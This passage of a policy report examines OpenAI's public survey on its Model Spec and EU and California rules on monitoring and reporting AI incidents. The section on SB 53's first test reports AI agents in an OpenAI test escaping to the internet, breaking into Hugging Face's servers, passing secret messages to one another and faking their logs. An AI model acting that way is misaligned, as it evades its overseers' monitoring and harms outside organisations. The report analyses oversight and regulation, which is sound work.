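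The figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. The model might therefore have agreed with people because of that training, even where the text was vague.

The number of participants also makes the results look more precise than they are. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria from the survey, covering 986 prompts with an average of about 17 participants each. If 17 people split evenly over an answer, the margin of error is

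1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 17) ≈ 24 percentage points

The survey can therefore show a pattern across many prompts about politics, but it provides little evidence of what the public thinks of any single prompt.

### From disagreement to a new rule

People and the ranker agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

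OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's judgements closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The second method showed that people would want ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the first had missed, but a researcher could not read responses from a million people.

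OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned products and risks that participants had not considered. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, the old rule on political persuasion allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI declined, citing the danger of individualised political targeting on a large scale, and clarified the rule instead.

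The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party, and uses examples to show the limit.

| Request | What ChatGPT should do |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for a candidate | Write it |
| "Change my view", from a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for a candidate | Give information and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring the persuasion to him |
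| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer a letter that does not target him |
| Posts to stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 | Refuse |

OpenAI is cautious even about the father's case, which looks harmless because he asked to be persuaded. Its reason is that anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

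Participants who wanted political help thus got a clearer statement of what OpenAI already allowed, but OpenAI kept the limit they had objected to. That limit still applied a year later. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, updated in August 2026, bars all users from creating individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one before it is sent.

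Changing the published rules in response to public input also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave differently. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation.

### Erotica for adults

A large share of participants also wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had said for some time that it was exploring this, and users had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in 2024. But OpenAI deferred the change in August 2025, saying it needed more research and product work to do it responsibly.

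Less than two months later, Sam Altman announced that erotica was coming. The Decoder reports that he had not warned his staff and that OpenAI had introduced its expert council on well-being only hours before. Altman defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

The council was reportedly unanimous in warning that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access it. OpenAI kept working on the feature anyway, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point the company's age system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next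 Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The survey seems to have mattered little to any of these decisions. Participants' support did not get the feature launched, and Altman announced it before OpenAI had resolved the problems it had cited as its reason for waiting. Work continued despite the council's warning, and the feature stalled only when people with more influence over the company also objected and the technical problems persisted.

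### How the companies have revised their rules since

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey with several improvements. The October version also includes an example in which ChatGPT should agree to criticise "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. This may be another result of the survey, since participants had disagreed with the Model Spec over criticism of pseudoscience.

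OpenAI's release notes do not credit a public survey for three later revisions. In October the company added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance, problems it had been addressing with the help of clinicians. In December it added principles for users under 18. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one regular source of changes, alongside problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products.

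In a second OpenAI study, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people to test whether the criteria from the first survey could predict how people would rank new answers. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on those criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores agreed with the participants' combined ranking about 75% of the time.

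Those criteria also show disagreements that a combined ranking hides. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of the data that keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

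Anthropic has moved further from public voting. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the reasons for its rules. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expected to consult specialists again in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology. Experts can find flaws that a quick vote would miss, but Anthropic chooses the experts, and they do not represent Claude's users.

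### Who can influence a decision

Surveys are only one way for outsiders to influence a company, and probably one of the weakest.

| Form of input | Example | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Survey or vote | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Advice that the company can decline |
| Expert panel | OpenAI's council on well-being | Advice, with some extra weight if members object publicly or resign |
| User feedback | Complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o | No formal power, but users can leave |
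| People harmed | The families suing OpenAI | None inside the company; courts can order compensation or changes |

User feedback can change a product quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and later brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers who missed it. But feedback favours what current users enjoy, and their thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the flattery.

The people with the most relevant experience, those hurt by a chatbot's answers or users, have the least access to the companies that write the rules. Neither Anthropic, for its vote, nor OpenAI, for its survey, set out to recruit them. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably include hardly anyone whose photograph a stranger had sexualised with Grok. People who have been harmed mostly influence companies from outside, through lawsuits, journalists and regulators. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian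 police only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A company could instead pay victims and the groups that support them to review a rule before it takes effect. Staff can object from inside, as Microsoft's did over Israel, but they risk their jobs.

### Participation without control

Researchers have long criticised consultation that gives the public no more power than before. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing ensures that officials will act on what they hear. Sloane and colleagues (2020) apply a similar argument to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* and warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make its product look more legitimate.

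Disagreements between the public and the company are the best test of who had control. OpenAI adopted a political clarification that fitted its existing policy, but turned down or deferred the two best-documented requests to relax a limit. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also notes that the company kept the final decision. On this record, the critics are right that participants influenced the rules but did not control them.

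The charge of participation-washing is harder to support. OpenAI published requests it had declined, gave reasons, released the data, and listed doubts about legitimacy among the study's limitations. A company that only wanted good publicity could have reported only the 80% agreement. Still, OpenAI chose the prompts, built the ranker, interpreted the answers and judged the proposals. It could give participants more power with little effort by showing them the final wording and publishing how many supported it. Letting an outside panel delay a change would go further, and would have given the well-being council's warning some practical effect.

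### Limits that should not depend on a majority

OpenAI's main defence is that some rules should not follow popular opinion. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and the company is less willing to change those near the top. The bans on targeted political manipulation and on sexual content involving minors both have the highest rank, called "root", so no user or business customer can override them.

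This defence is strong where a rule protects people other than the user. If most of Grok's users had voted to allow sexualised edits of strangers' photographs, the strangers would still have had a right to refuse. Anthropic's 2026 constitution similarly includes a few prohibitions that no user or business can override, such as the one on creating child sexual abuse material.

It is also fairly strong for political targeting, because of how OpenAI designed the survey. Participants ranked answers to individual prompts, without necessarily considering the wider effects on society. A single letter tailored to one voter does little damage, but a campaign could send a different one to every voter in a country. People who had considered that possibility might have ranked the answers differently. This is a reason not to follow their first response, but also to explain the risk and ask them again.

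The defence is weaker for erotica, where the users are adults and the content is fictional. These users' preferences should count for a lot, and the main objections are that children may get past the age check and that users may become dependent. OpenAI could measure both. It could also announce in advance what error rate in its age checks would be low enough, then publish the results, so that the public could tell whether safety was still the reason for the delay.

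## Legal duties to monitor and report in the European Union and California

OpenAI can choose whether to publish its age-check error rates, but the European Union and California have made some monitoring and reporting compulsory. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for failures of specialised systems and for catastrophes, so much of the everyday misuse of chatbots falls outside them.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

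The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it falls under certain EU product safety laws or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while a general chatbot usually is not.

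Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider must write a monitoring plan, collect performance data from deployers and other sources, and check whether the system still meets the Act's standards, such as those for accuracy and human oversight. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might compare rejection rates for men and women every month. Police forces that use a system do not have to give the provider sensitive operational data, so providers will have the least information about one of the areas where mistakes can do the most harm.

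Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. A serious incident is a failure or other event involving the system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
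- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The Act also sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident, such as an employer using a hiring tool, must tell the provider at once, and then the regulator.

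These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU gave final approval to a delay. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

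### The code of practice for general models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk.

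A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines. They closely match those in Article 73.

| What happened | Article 73, for high-risk systems | Code of practice, for the most capable general models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
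| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days (2 if the breach is widespread) | 15 days |

Under the code, the deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Companies also have to look for incidents in sources outside their own logs, such as police reports, news stories and social media, and give users and business customers a way to report them. If an incident continues, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

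Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

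Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures against it. They doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to oversee AI agents, which act over long periods with little supervision. They also warn that splitting powers between national authorities and the AI Office could delay a response. That could happen when an agent built by one company on another company's model causes harm, because the two companies may answer to different regulators.

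### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
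2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evade control.

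Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's confidential portal, but the law requires the office to review only the developers' reports. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

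California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not know which developers the law covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be covered as of 26 January 2026.

### The first test of the law

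The first serious test of SB 53 involved a developer's own models rather than misuse by a customer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

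At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Faked logs look like deception aimed at monitoring, and OpenAI had apparently designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the faked logs did. The definition is too vague to make reporting reliable, because it leaves doubt about whether a company must report an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

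OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. By 30 September, it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The models had bypassed these organisations' security controls, or disrupted or otherwise harmed their websites or services. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its models' security.

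OpenAI has also faced two complaints about the parts of SB 53 that require companies to publish safety documents and follow them. In February, a watchdog accused it of breaking the law with a new coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty.

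It is also unclear how well companies are following the reporting rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### Proposals to widen the law

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to have stronger cybersecurity and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models. In November Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor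 promised to act quickly.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to amend SB 53. According to her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), incidents like those of the summer would count.

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
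| Size of model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Checks on large developers | The company's own published plan | Evaluators assigned by the state and placed inside the company |

Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, reports the lower size threshold in *RTFB*, his reading of it, and says the attorney general is a co-sponsor. The bill's reporting changes are well suited to addressing the summer's attacks, but Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no duty to report a user who plans violence.

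Federal law could block some of California's requirements. A bipartisan draft in Congress would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws that combine transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

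### SB 243 and companion chatbots

A second California law, SB 243, deals with harms much closer to those of ordinary chatbot use. Since January 2026, it has applied to companion chatbots, meaning systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

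From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data, which must not identify anyone. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the attorney general.

The referral counts, like counts of banned accounts, will be hard to compare between companies because a high count may reflect more users in distress or a more sensitive detector. The state could make the counts more informative by also asking how many users each service has and how often its detector is wrong.

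### One incident under each law

A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A large AI company has signed the EU code, and its chatbot counts as a companion under SB 243. On 1 March its reviewers ban a man who has written for weeks about attacking his former colleagues, but they do not tell the police. On 1 September he kills two people at his old office. The company recognises his name in the news on 3 September, checks his chats, and finds that its model had helped him work out when the building would be busiest.

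Suppose all the laws are in full effect, and the attack happens in Lyon for the EU laws and in Sacramento for California's.

| Law | Report required after the ban? | Report required after the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | No, because nobody has yet come to harm | Yes, to the AI Office by 13 September, if the model's help contributed to the deaths |
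| SB 53 | No | No |
| SB 243 | No | No |

SB 53's 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, not every threat to life. The attack would not qualify even if the man had killed 60 people, because the model did not help with a weapon of mass destruction, act on its own or escape control. Under SB 243, if the man had also mentioned suicide and the chatbot had given him a crisis number, the company would include that referral in its yearly count.

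Under the code, the answer depends on whether the company itself judges that the chatbot led to the deaths. If the model had refused every request and urged the man to seek help, the company could reasonably decide that the chatbot had not. It would base that decision on chats that only the company could read.

Another European law might require a company to report to the police before the attack. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a likely crime against someone's life. The danger need not be imminent, so the threshold is lower than the one OpenAI uses for referrals. But lawmakers wrote the article for services that store what users post, and it is uncertain whether it covers private chats with an AI model. It clearly applies to a social network such as X, which the Commission is investigating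 under the same Act over Grok's images.

None of the four laws in the table would have required the company to call the police in March. The Tumbler Ridge families are instead relying on the general law of negligence and defective products, under which a court decides afterwards what the company should have done.

### What outsiders can learn without a legal duty

Where no law requires disclosure, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough information. Some companies supplied the information, and the researchers compiled it for the others.

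The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since made the test harder, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. They found companies especially secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The last two matter most for misuse, because outsiders need this information to judge whether a company's enforcement is working.

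The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully disclosing a poor system. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, so it has fewer embarrassing facts about teenagers or people in distress to reveal. OpenAI's newer figures on usage and police referrals show that a company can publish more without exposing anyone's chats.

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, are another source. That database collects cases largely from news reports, so it can help show how harms happen but not how often. Researchers have proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Sharing reports would help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

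Outside researchers also need protection, because a company's terms may forbid the tests that would reveal a weakness, and researchers who run them can lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. An attacker could pose as a researcher to exploit such a promise. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, which would also mean that companies would not have to choose their own critics.

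The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows why voluntary access is not enough. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they revealed much of what the public knows about the attack. But Mission Local reports that they could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company responded. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

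### Objections to the reporting laws

A report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Companies often object that reporting takes staff away from fixing the problem, but that objection is weak for a report this short. Even if OpenAI had filed a separate report for each of the 100 organisations it notified, the work would have been small for a company of its size.

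The objection becomes stronger as the definition widens. OpenAI's estimates imply that over a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning. A law requiring a report on each case would overwhelm any office that received the reports and expose many people's private troubles. Yearly totals like those in SB 243 make more sense for harms this common, while individual reports suit rare and severe events.

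Short deadlines involve a similar tradeoff. Staff can hardly establish what happened in an hour, so they may file a vague or mistaken report. But even a bare warning can help the police, or help another company protect itself. Both the EU rules and SB 53 let companies add details later.

Critics of SB 53 more often complain that it demands too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that SB 53 should produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules, but accepts that California must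 make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The hack supports the critics on this point, because it was the most informative incident of the law's first year and SB 53 did not require a report of it.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in 2027. Secrecy can encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. But if only two or three companies file reports, the public may learn almost nothing from the totals. A total of zero would be even less informative, because the public could not tell whether no incidents had occurred, none had qualified for reporting, or companies had not complied.

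American aviation has a better arrangement. Pilots and other staff report safety problems confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. California could also publish reports without identifying details once a developer has fixed the weakness. It could also publish a short explanation whenever it decides that a known incident falls below the threshold. It did so for the Hugging Face attack only when lawmakers asked.
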